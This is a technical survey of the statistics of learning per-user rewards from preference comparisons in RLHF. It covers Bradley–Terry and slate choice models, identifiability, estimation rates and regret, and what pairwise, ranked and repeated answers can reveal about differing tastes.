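# Learning user-specific rewards from preference data when users differ: identifiability, estimation rates and regret

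## User rewards, choice models and what a guarantee states

Preference-based reward learning is a family of statistical methods that use many choices people make between two or more alternatives to estimate a score, called a reward, for each alternative. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to human comparisons of a language model's responses and then tune the model towards responses with a high reward. The statistics are much older. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the basic model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Its traditional uses are in psychometrics, social choice and sports.

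Standard RLHF fits a single reward for everyone, which assumes that all annotators choose by the same rule. But annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When people want different things, each person has their own reward. Answers pooled from all of them may or may not be enough to recover these rewards, and a theorem that they are enough can mean several different things.

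### Two users and three responses

Suppose that Ana and Ben each ask a language model what a mortgage is, and that the model has three candidate responses. Response A takes two sentences, response B fills a page with a worked example, and response C gives the payment formula and little else. A user reward is a function that scores a response to a prompt for one particular user. Ana wants a quick answer and Ben wants to understand the thing, so their rewards might look like this:

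| Response | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Ana picks it out of the three | Ben picks it out of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (two sentences) | 2 | 0 | 67% | 9% |
| B (worked example) | 1 | 2 | 24% | 67% |
| C (formula) | 0 | 1 | 9% | 24% |

The percentages come from a choice model, which links rewards to the probability of each choice. For two responses, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user prefers the first to the second with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are their rewards, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. Ana's reward for A is 1 higher than for B and 2 higher than for C, so she prefers A to B in 73% of comparisons and A to C in 88%. For a slate, a set of K responses from which the user picks the best, the multinomial logit model makes the probability of choosing each response proportional to e raised to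 its reward. When K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) uses this slate model and gives every user a separate reward.

One way to derive these formulas is to suppose that a user perceives each reward with an independent random error and picks the response with the highest perceived reward. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the multinomial logit model. Reward differences are therefore measured relative to the size of the noise in the user's own answers.

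The slate model has a well-known weakness when two options are nearly identical. Under the model, Ana is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B whether or not C is also on offer, a property called Luce's choice axiom. If we replace C with a near-copy of A, someone who regards the two short answers as one option should still pick B about 27% of the time, but the multinomial logit model gives B a probability of 16%. Such near-copies are plausible because several samples from one language model often resemble each other.

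### Fitting the reward, and what no data can fix

Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, selects the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the preference loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to those choices. Even the true reward has a positive loss, because choices are noisy. When Ana compares A with B, the true probabilities of 73% and 27% give an expected loss of 0.58, while a model that assigns 50% to each has a loss of 0.69. The difference of 0.11 is that model's excess preference loss, which is zero only when the model's choice probabilities are correct.

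Even the correct choice probabilities don't fully determine the reward. If we add 10 to each of Ana's rewards, A, B and C score 12, 11 and 10, but her choice probabilities stay the same. The factor e^10 appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes no ranking probability. When each user has their own reward, the added constant can differ by user as well as by prompt, so only reward differences between responses for the same user and prompt are identifiable.

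Kang remedies this with a convention, subtracting from each user's reward its average under the reference policy, the fixed model that generates the candidate responses. If that policy produces A, B and C equally often, Ana's centred rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and Ben's are −1, 1 and 0. Centring loses nothing of practical use, because it changes neither the choice probabilities nor which response has the highest reward. Other papers make the rewards sum to zero or fix one response's reward at zero, which has the same effect.

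Centring still doesn't make Ana's and Ben's rewards comparable. Because the constants are lost, choices alone cannot show which of them is better off overall. Differences in reward aren't directly comparable between users either. Several of the models that Liu and colleagues review multiply the reward by an annotator's reliability β, so the preference probability becomes σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). If each user has a separate reward, the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a careless user with strong preferences looks the same as a careful user with mild ones. This doesn't affect the choice of each user's best response, since a positive β keeps the order, but it matters a good deal when averaging rewards across users.

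### What the records contain

What can be learned about users' rewards depends on what each record contains besides the choice. In anonymous data, we cannot tell which answers came from the same person. Suppose Ana and Ben contribute equally many comparisons of each pair. In the pooled records, A beats B in 42.5% of cases, the average of Ana's 73.1% and Ben's 11.9%; A beats C in 57.5% and B beats C in 73.1%. The best-fitting single reward is 0 for A, 0.43 for B and −0.43 for C. It ranks B first, which matches Ben's preferences but not Ana's. The fit is slightly off, predicting 60% for B over A where the data have 57.5%, but a misfit of that size could have many causes. In general, a mixture of several user rewards is not identifiable from anonymous pairwise answers.

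Linked answers are several answers from one person whose name the learner doesn't know. Suppose each person compares A with B and A with C. If Ana and Ben are equally common, A wins both comparisons in 34% of cases. It would win both in only 24% if everyone chose with the pooled probabilities. The higher rate shows that some people consistently like A, which no set of isolated answers can show. A learner with linked answers may find out what kinds of people exist and how common they are, without being able to recognize Ana later.

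Labelled data attach a user identifier to every answer. Anyone can then compute Ana's 73% as a frequency from her records, and the resulting reward applies to an identifiable user. Each of Kang's records contains a prompt, a user index, a slate and a choice. PRISM, a public dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, contains feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models, with demographic and other information about each participant.

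### Identifiability, rate and regret

A reward is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would be enough to recover it. Fang and colleagues define identifiability conditional on the comparison graph, which has an edge between two items if someone compares them. In a single Bradley–Terry model, rewards are identifiable if the graph is connected and the rewards satisfy one constraint, such as summing to zero. If Ana only compares A with B, every value for C fits her answers equally well. Generic identifiability, a weaker notion that is useful for mixtures, allows uniqueness to fail only on a set of parameter values of measure zero.

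The rate is the speed at which the estimation error falls as the number of comparisons n grows. It indicates how much data is enough, which identifiability does not. With small samples, maximum likelihood can fail completely. If Ana compares A with B three times, there is a 39% chance that she picks A every time, and maximum likelihood then sends the reward difference to infinity. A finite estimate exists only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Practitioners keep the estimate finite by bounding the reward or penalizing large values.

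Regret is the true reward of the user's best response minus the true reward of the response that the learned reward ranks first. Kang averages it over prompts and users. If everyone is served B, Ana's regret is 1 and Ben's is 0, so the average is 0.5. The margin, the gap in true reward between a user's best response and the second best, is 1 for both of them. Once the estimated reward of every response is within half the margin of its true reward, the learned reward ranks the user's best response first and regret is zero. But a learned reward can be accurate on average over the compared responses and still rank a bad one first, because picking the highest estimate favours responses whose reward the model overestimates.

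### The single-reward baseline

The reference result for one shared reward comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume a linear reward: a known function φ turns each prompt and response into d features, and the reward is the weighted sum θ·φ. In a language model, φ would typically be what remains of the network after removing its last layer. Feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector θ has length at most B. From n pairwise comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

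‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

Here C is a universal constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the formula usable when the data include no comparisons in some directions. The bound comes from dividing the slope of the loss at the true θ by the curvature of the loss, which gives the distance to the minimum. The slope is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so its size scales as √(d/n). The curvature is at least γ in every direction that the data cover.

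The norm on the left weights errors by Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and Σ is the data covariance, the average over comparisons of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ, with φ₁ and φ₀ the features of the two responses. Without the λ term, the squared norm is the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences on the pairs that people compared. Pairs that nobody compared are left out of this average, and rare pairs barely affect it. Suppose 99% of Ana's comparisons are between A and B and 1% are between B and C. A mean squared error of 0.01 is then compatible with an error of 1 in the predicted difference between B and C, which is as large as the true difference.

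The reward bound enters through γ, and it enters exponentially. With LB = 1, the factor 1/γ² is about 26. With LB = 5 it is about 22,600, so the same guarantee takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. The reason is that at a reward difference of 5 the worse response wins only about once in 150 comparisons, and answers that are almost certain in advance carry little information. (Two rewards that each lie within LB of zero can in fact differ by 2LB, and the corresponding theorem for splitting rankings into pairs has 2LB in the exponent.)

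This bound extends work by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, on a fixed list of d items with one score each. They proved that the squared error in the covariance norm falls as d/n for any connected choice of pairs, and that no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. Without a bound on the scores, the worst-case error is infinite. In ordinary squared distance, the error depends on which pairs are compared. Comparing all pairs equally often gives an error of order d²/n, but a chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbours gives at least d³/n. The error from numerical ratings scales the same way as the error from comparisons, up to constants.

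From estimation error to regret there is a further step, and here plain maximum likelihood can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their alternative is pessimistic: for each way of responding, take the lowest average reward that any θ within the error bound allows, and choose the way for which this lowest value is highest. Its regret is at most the right-hand side of the bound above times a coverage factor,

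‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_best − v)‖,

where φ_best is the average feature vector of the best responses, I is the identity matrix and v is any fixed reference vector. The factor is small when the data compare the best responses thoroughly with something familiar. Subtracting v is centring in another guise. Take two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in the second feature. Without v the factor grows without limit as λ shrinks, merely because nobody can estimate the weight of a feature that never varies; with v = (1, 0) it is at most 1. For problems with a bounded coverage factor, a matching lower bound shows that √(d/n) is the best possible order of regret. In simulations on the four-response problem, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size, the estimate converged in the covariance norm while the greedy choice stayed bad and the pessimistic one improved.

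### Rankings, slates and splitting into pairs

Zhu and colleagues also treat feedback in which an annotator ranks all K responses. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of a ranking is a product of multinomial logit choices, first from K responses, then from the remaining K − 1, and so on. One can maximise this likelihood directly, or split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as the developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT did. Both estimates converge. The full likelihood has the worse finite-sample bound, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, but Zhu and colleagues think their analysis is loose there. In the large-sample limit, the full likelihood has the smaller variance. It also had the smaller error in their simulations with three features, and the difference was larger at K = 9 than at K = 4. The method was used in the early open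 models Starling 7B and 34B, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the survey by Liu and colleagues.

A full ranking gives more information than a slate choice, where the user names only the favourite. For slate choices, Shah and colleagues showed that the number of options affects the constants in the bound but not the d/n rate. They deliberately kept the number small, citing advice from psychology not to ask people about more than seven options at once.

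Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, objected that the older guarantees get worse as rankings get longer, even though longer rankings contain more information. They summarise the 2023 regret bound as e^B·K²·√(d/n), with features of length at most 1. In their own setting, the learner chooses which responses to show in each round, favouring the slates it is most uncertain about. After n rounds with K responses each, the leading term of the regret is d/√(Kn), so larger slates help. The exponential dependence on the reward bound appears only in a second term that shrinks as 1/n, but that term contains a factor e^(6B), about 400 at B = 1, so the improvement shows only after many rounds. Their lower bound is d/(K√n), which is smaller than the leading term by a factor of √K.

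Lee and colleagues, unlike Zhu and colleagues, favor splitting rankings into pairs, which matches the leading term, takes less computation and did better in their experiments. The two findings don't really conflict, because Zhu and colleagues compared two estimators on the same rankings, whereas the full-likelihood version of the newer method also has to approximate an average over rankings when it selects slates. The split version can skip this step. The case for the full likelihood still holds for rankings that have already been collected.

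### What later surveys add

The 2023 bound controls an average error over compared pairs. Much of the theory that Fang and colleagues survey controls the largest error over all items, which is the error that matters for ranking. If each pair of N items appears in the data at random with the same probability, maximum likelihood controls this largest error once that probability is of order (log N)/N, which is roughly when the comparison graph becomes connected. Related results give the limiting distribution of the estimates, which can be used to construct confidence intervals. Most of this theory concerns a fixed list of items, such as tennis players. Liu and colleagues stress that RLHF is harder because the responses are new for every prompt and the reward is a function over all of them.

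The surveys also describe where the choice model breaks down. A Bradley–Terry reward implies a consistent order, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average reward, one for each subgroup, one for each person or some robust compromise. This question has to be settled before any rate can be stated, and the single-reward theorems assume an answer to it.

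Even with labelled data, applying the baseline to each user separately would take an unrealistic number of answers per user. The feature vector of Mistral 7B, a small open language model, has 4,096 entries, so bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1, where n is the number of answers from one user, takes some 410,000 comparisons before multiplying by 1/γ². Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually occupy far fewer dimensions, which would lower the figure, but even 50 effective dimensions would mean 5,000 answers from every user. Learning user rewards from realistic amounts of feedback therefore requires some assumption that makes one user's answers informative about another's reward.

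## What pooled pairwise answers without user labels reveal

In anonymous data, the probability that a response a wins against a response b is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over everyone who might have answered. With r_u for the reward of user u, it is

p(a, b) = average over users u of σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b)).

If a new user answers each time, the answers for a pair (a, b) are independent, and each favors a with probability p(a, b). More answers give a better estimate of p(a, b) but no other information. Two populations with the same p for every pair therefore produce data with the same distribution, however different their users' rewards are.

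Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat these probabilities as what comparison data encode, whether or not a reward generates them. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the single reward whose choice probabilities are closest to p. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. This average is the excess preference loss.

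A single reward can fit the pooled answers exactly only if the odds p(a, b)/p(b, a) equal h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h. Since h cancels around a cycle, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. For Ana and Ben, the odds are 0.74, 2.72 and 0.74, which multiply to 1.49, so their best-fitting single reward was slightly off. With enough comparisons of all three pairs, a developer could notice that the product isn't 1 and conclude that the users don't share one Bradley–Terry reward, although a perfect fit wouldn't show that they do.

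### Opposite tastes and indifference

Suppose half of a population has Ana's centred reward r (1 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C) and the other half has −r. Ana's half picks A over B 73.1% of the time and the other half 26.9%, which averages to 50%. For A over C, the figures are 88.1% and 11.9%, which also average to 50%. The same happens for every pair, every prompt and every r, because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1 for any reward difference d. A population indifferent between all responses also gives 50% for every pair, so no amount of anonymous pairwise data can distinguish the two populations.

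Each half of the population loses 2 units of reward when it gets the other half's favourite, but the pooled fit doesn't reveal this. A constant reward has an expected preference loss of 0.69, the lowest any model can reach on these data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable, meaning that uniqueness fails only on a measure-zero set of parameters. The mirror-image case, with equal shares of r and −r, belongs to that set. According to Fang and colleagues, the result holds when the data compare every pair among at least five responses. Counting unknowns suggests why. With five responses, each type has four reward differences, and the first type's share brings the total to nine unknowns, against ten pair probabilities. With four responses, there are seven unknowns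 and only six probabilities.

The theorem is of limited use in practice. As the population approaches the mirror-image case, all the pair probabilities approach 50%, and telling the types apart takes more and more data. The only information about types is in how the probabilities depart from the single-reward pattern, so the method needs every user to follow the logistic formula exactly. Many preference datasets also contain only two responses per prompt, including HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers.

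### The average reward

A developer who has to give everyone the same response might settle for the average reward across users. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain why this is a natural target in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Choices don't reveal the additive constant in each user's reward, so a sensible rule for combining users should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the users' rewards do this, which rules out, for example, maximising the reward of the worst-off user.

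Anonymous pairs don't determine the average reward either, or even which of two responses has the higher one. Suppose two thirds of users prefer A to B by 1 unit and one third prefer B by 3.23 units. A wins 73.1% of the time in the larger group and 3.8% in the smaller, which makes 50% overall, but B's average reward is 0.41 higher. If we swap the names of the responses, A's average is 0.41 higher and the split is still 50%. The overall win rate isn't the logistic function of the average reward difference because the logistic function flattens out, so a preference more than three times as strong moves the choice probability only twice as far from 50%.

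*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when users choose without noise, no deterministic learning rule ranks responses by average reward in every population, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to all continuous choice models, including Bradley–Terry, and to algorithms that are only required to beat chance by some fixed amount. Both are worst-case results, so they are compatible with the generic identifiability of two types.

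Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, the fitted reward ranks responses by average reward if each response's rewards scatter around their average independently and with the same distribution. This assumption is more plausible for random errors of judgement than for taste, because someone who likes one short answer will probably like the next one too.

### The Borda count

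In general, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a scoring rule from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the probability that it wins against a randomly drawn one:

BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ_b p(a, b),

where N is the number of responses and p(a, a) counts as ½. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data contain all pairs equally often, a has a higher fitted reward than b exactly when it has a higher Borda count. The proof uses the condition for a minimum of the preference loss. At the minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response must equal its number of wins in the data:

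Σ_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

The left side grows with r̂(a), so a response with more wins needs a higher fitted reward. Penalising large rewards doesn't alter the order.

For Ana and Ben, the Borda counts are 0.50 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C, and the average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The two orders agree here, but they can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A minority value the information a great deal. The Borda count depends mostly on how often people prefer a response, not on how strongly, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. The two orders can differ even when the majority favours the response with the higher average reward in every pair.

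The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer happens to compare. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user give three responses the rewards (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average reward, and it also has the highest Borda count when the third response's share of the comparisons is 2%. When that share rises to 4%, the first response has the highest Borda count. More data wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appears could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136. These rewards come from multiple-choice survey answers, so the figures show that the effect is plausible with real opinions but don't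 measure how often it occurs in RLHF.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to detect such hidden differences by fitting a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they fitted normal distributions, the response explained 89% of the variance in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to extract harmful answers, a single reward fitted to the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their fitted distributions lowered this rate to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the mean of the distributions gave a rate of 32%, so the improvement came from penalizing contested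 responses.

The limits of anonymous pairs still apply to this method. It computes each choice probability as if one person scored the first response and another person, drawn independently, scored the second. If Ana's half of the users and the other half have opposite preferences, every choice probability is 50%. Normal distributions with equal means fit these probabilities perfectly whatever their variances, so the fitted variance is arbitrary. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the method recovers the true distribution.

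### One split, many explanations

An even split on a question can come from two opposed camps, from people who answer at random, or from people who would rather not choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which explanations are compatible with a given split. They assume neither rewards nor the Bradley–Terry formula. A question is a prompt with two responses in a fixed order. A person's true answer is +1 for the first response, −1 for the second or 0 for neither, where 0 covers ties, refusals and responses that the person can't compare. Each person has a stable type z, with an average answer m(z) and a probability a(z) of answering 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

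- aggregate preference μ, the average of m(z);
- persistent disagreement τ, the variance of m(z) between people;
- non-binary mass α, the average of a(z).

Persistent disagreement excludes the randomness within each person's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model without ties, a user with reward difference d has m = 2σ(d) − 1. If half the users have d = 1 and half have d = −1, then m is 0.46 for the first half and −0.46 for the second, so μ = 0, τ = 0.21 and α = 0.

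Many annotation forms demand a choice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person whose true answer is 0 then tosses a fair coin, so the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. This determines μ. For τ and α, every combination is possible that satisfies

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If the first response wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4, α can be any value up to 0.6, and τ can be any value up to 0.84 − α.

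The upper limits on α and τ both follow from a bound on one person's average answer m. Let a be the share of that person's answers that are 0. Then |m| ≤ 1 − a, and averaging this over people gives the limit on α. Since m² ≤ |m|, we also have m² ≤ 1 − a, and averaging this over people gives the limit on τ, which is τ + μ² ≤ 1 − α.

To show that every point in the region can occur, Saravanan and colleagues construct two populations with the same μ and α. In one, everybody is alike and τ is 0. In the other, some people always choose the first response, some always choose the second, and a share α always answers 0. For a 70% split with α = 0.2, these shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and τ reaches its limit of 0.64. Mixing the two populations in different proportions leaves μ and α unchanged and produces every τ in between.

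In this model, a type's answers to different questions can be unrelated, so its answers to one question don't constrain its answers to another. More can be identified in the theorem on two Bradley–Terry types because the same two rewards must explain all ten pairs.

No statistical test can resolve this ambiguity. If a divided population and a uniform one have the same μ on every question, their forced choices have the same distribution at any sample size. A test that wrongly reports "divided" for the uniform population with probability x therefore wrongly reports "uniform" for the divided one with probability 1 − x, so at least one of these error probabilities is 50% or more. A developer can't tell from such data whether to personalise, average out noise or ask people for more detail.

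If undecided people pick one response more often than the other, instead of flipping a fair coin, even μ is no longer identifiable. For example, the first response can get 70% of the answers when 30% of people prefer it, 30% prefer the second, and 40% have no preference but pick the first.

### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

Asking the same person the same question twice can separate settled tastes from random answers. If the two answers are independent given the person's type, their product has mean m(z)². Averaged over people, this is μ² + τ, so the covariance of the two answers is τ. Equivalently, the rate at which two different people disagree is τ/2 higher than the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer.

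If the reward difference is 1, a user in either half of the r and −r population gives the same answer twice with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or about 61%. This probability is 79% if the difference is 2 and 50% in the indifferent population.

Shirali and colleagues use the same comparison to estimate how much rewards vary. To first order, the variance across users of the reward difference is τ/(4s²), where s is the slope of the logistic function at the average difference. In the example, this gives 0.85, while the true variance is 1. They prove that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over records can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous pairs.

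Repeats don't reveal α, because someone who tosses a coin for lack of an opinion tosses a new one the second time. A "neither" button does, if people use it whenever their true answer is 0. The share who press it is α, and μ is the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. The button alone leaves τ unknown, so identifying all three quantities takes both additions. Four populations that look identical under forced choice show the difference:

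| Population | First response wins | Same answer when asked twice | Presses "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference to report | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Rewards r and −r, difference of 1 | 50% | 61% | 0% |
| Two camps that never waver | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The button lumps ties together with refusals and with responses that people can't compare, and Saravanan and colleagues show that separating these requires separate buttons. People with a mild preference may also press it to save effort. Even with both additions, a developer learns how divided people are on each question but not each type's reward. Learning those rewards requires answers that connect several responses, as three-way comparisons do.

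### How many repeats are needed

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule for each question. If α is above a threshold, ask for more detail. Otherwise personalise if τ is above a threshold, and treat the disagreement as noise if it isn't. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true τ or α and its threshold. To get all Q questions right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to collect for each question

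- (32/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) people who answer twice,
- (128/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) forced choices,
- (2/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) answers with the "neither" option.

They tested the rule on 360 simulated questions, 120 for each of the three actions, with both thresholds at 0.15 and the same values of μ in each group. Γ is 0.13 here, so at δ = 5% the formulas require about 20,000 repeats, 81,000 forced choices and 1,300 answers with the "neither" option per question. The simulation used 512 forced choices, at most 64 repeats and at most 64 answers with the "neither" option. They report that the rule reliably recovered all three actions when it had both repeats and the "neither" option. With repeats alone it never asked for more detail, and with the "neither" option alone it never personalised.

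With 64 repeats, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, nearly as large as the 0.13 gap between the noise questions and the threshold, so some errors must remain. The baseline that used only forced choices was a fixed rule that always answered "noise", so its score of one third holds by construction. The simulated answers come from the same model as the theorems, so the test checks the algebra but provides no evidence about how people behave.

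The formulas also need far more data than a simple check of whether people are divided. On one question, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 170 people who answer twice to tell 61% agreement from 50%. To learn only whether people are divided on average, a developer can spread the repeats over many questions, with one person answering each question twice and another answering it once. On average, the disagreement rate between the two people then exceeds the rate between one person's two answers by half the average τ.

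### When people remember their first answer

All of this assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type. Someone who remembers the first answer, or wants to seem consistent, may just repeat it. If a share c of people copy their first answer, the covariance rises from τ to τ + c(1 − μ² − τ). In the indifferent population the true τ is 0, but if 21% of people copy, 61% give the same answer twice, the same share as with the two opposed types. A modest amount of copying can therefore be mistaken for a deep division of tastes.

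Other habits inflate the estimate too. If some people always pick the response on the left and others always pick the one on the right, they appear to have different tastes until someone swaps the order. Saravanan and colleagues warn that τ can reflect stable differences in how people read the instructions, not only in what they value. Leaving a few weeks between the two questions makes copying less likely, but tastes can change in that time, so people agree with themselves less often than their tastes at any one moment would imply.

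## What rankings, slates and linked answers add

In the earlier example, half the users have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and the other half have the reverse. These users split evenly on every pair of responses. If each user instead sees all three responses and picks the best, then under the multinomial logit model, users in the first half pick A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. In the other half, the figures for A and C are swapped. Over the whole population, A and C each get 37.8% of the choices and B gets 24.5%, whereas an indifferent population would pick each response 33.3% of the time.

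If each user gives one answer, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 210 users to distinguish a 24.5% share for B from a 33.3% share, whereas no number of pairwise comparisons would be enough.

### How a third option helps

A user choosing the best of A, B and C picks B only if it beats both A and C on that occasion. Half the users tend to prefer A to B and the other half tend to prefer C to B, so B is rarely chosen. Pairwise comparisons don't show this because B's losses to A in one half of the users are offset by its wins over A in the other half.

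For a single user, the best-of-three probability follows from two pairwise probabilities. If the user prefers B to A with probability p and B to C with probability q, they pick B out of the three with probability

1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1).

Every user in the divided population has 26.9% for one of p and q and 73.1% for the other, so the formula gives 24.5%. An indifferent user has 50% for both, which gives 33.3%. The averages of p and q over users are 50% in both populations, but the formula isn't linear, so its average also depends on which values of p and q occur together in each user.

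A third option can also distinguish two divided populations that give the same results in pairwise comparisons, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues. In the first population, half the users give three responses the rewards 1, 1 and 0, and half give them −1, −1 and 0. In the second, half give them 1, −1 and 0, and half give them −1, 1 and 0. Users in both populations split 50–50 on every pair, but when they choose among all three responses, they pick the third 36.6% of the time in the first population and 24.5% in the second.

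One slate alone doesn't prove that users differ, because a single shared reward of 0 for A and C and −0.43 for B also produces choices of 37.8% for A, 24.5% for B and 37.8% for C. Under that reward, however, A would beat B in 61% of pairwise comparisons, while the divided population gives 50%. The evidence that users differ is that no single reward fits both the pairs and the slate.

Together, pairs and best-of-three choices on the same three responses are as informative as full rankings. Anyone who prefers A to C either ranks A first or has only B above it, so

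P(B first, A second, C last) = p(A, C) − P(A picked out of A, B and C).

In the divided population this is 50% − 37.8% = 12.2%, compared with 16.7% under indifference. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, use the same identity with slates of three and four.

Splitting rankings into separate pairs works well when all users share one reward, but when users differ, it discards the information about which preferences go together. Two equal groups of users with opposite preferences then look like indifferent users again.

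### Recovering any distribution of tastes

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis ask when choices reveal the whole distribution of users' tastes (*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, 2024; AISTATS 2026). They assume that a known function ψ maps a prompt x and a response y to d features, and that each user's reward is β·ψ(x, y). The weights β vary across users with distribution f. If the features are relevance, informativeness and style, one user may care mostly about relevance and another about style. The learner gets one anonymous answer from each of an unlimited number of users and wants to recover f.

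If each answer is a pairwise comparison, f isn't identifiable. The proof is the example of β and −β in equal shares. If each answer is a choice among three or more responses, f is identifiable under three further conditions:

- The moments m_l, the averages of ‖β‖^l over users, are all finite and satisfy Carleman's condition, Σ m_l^(−1/l) = ∞.
- The feature vector of every option varies over an open set that contains zero.
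- The user weights are independent of the features that the user sees.

The theorem makes no assumption about the number of types or the shape of f. Chidambaram and colleagues take it from econometrics, where Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in 2012 for the random-coefficients logit model. That model goes back to two 1980 studies of the US car market. Car buyers put different weights on price and fuel economy, and each buys one car out of many, so sales figures are anonymous slate choices with one answer per person.

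A Taylor expansion shows why two options fail and three succeed. Suppose one of K options has the feature vector z and the others have zero features. A user with weights β picks that option with probability e^x/(e^x + K − 1), where x = β·z. For small x this equals

1/K + c₁x + c₂x² + …, with c₂ = (K − 1)(K − 2)/(2K³).

Averaged over users, the second-order term is c₂ times the mean of (β·z)². If c₂ isn't zero, varying z therefore reveals the variances and covariances of the user weights. When K = 2, c₂ and all later even coefficients are zero because σ(x) − ½ is odd. The data then don't depend on the even moments of f, so they can't distinguish a population split evenly between β and −β from an indifferent one, since the two differ only in those moments. With three or more options, no coefficient is zero, so the choice probabilities reveal every moment. Carleman's condition ensures that only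 one distribution has those moments.

The expansion also shows that, with enough variation in the features, pairs determine only f(β) − f(−β), which is how many more users have each set of weights than its opposite. For example, a population with 70% of users at β and 30% at −β produces the same pairwise answers as one with 40% at β and 60% indifferent. If no two types are opposites and nobody is indifferent, nothing cancels, so the shares recovered from pairs add up to 100%, which rules out hidden opposites. Pairs can therefore be enough to identify most populations with a few types, though not arbitrary distributions.

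### What the conditions require

Carleman's condition limits how fast a distribution's moments can grow. Chidambaram and colleagues note that normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it. Any distribution with bounded weights also satisfies it, including any distribution over finitely many types. Log-normal weights violate it.

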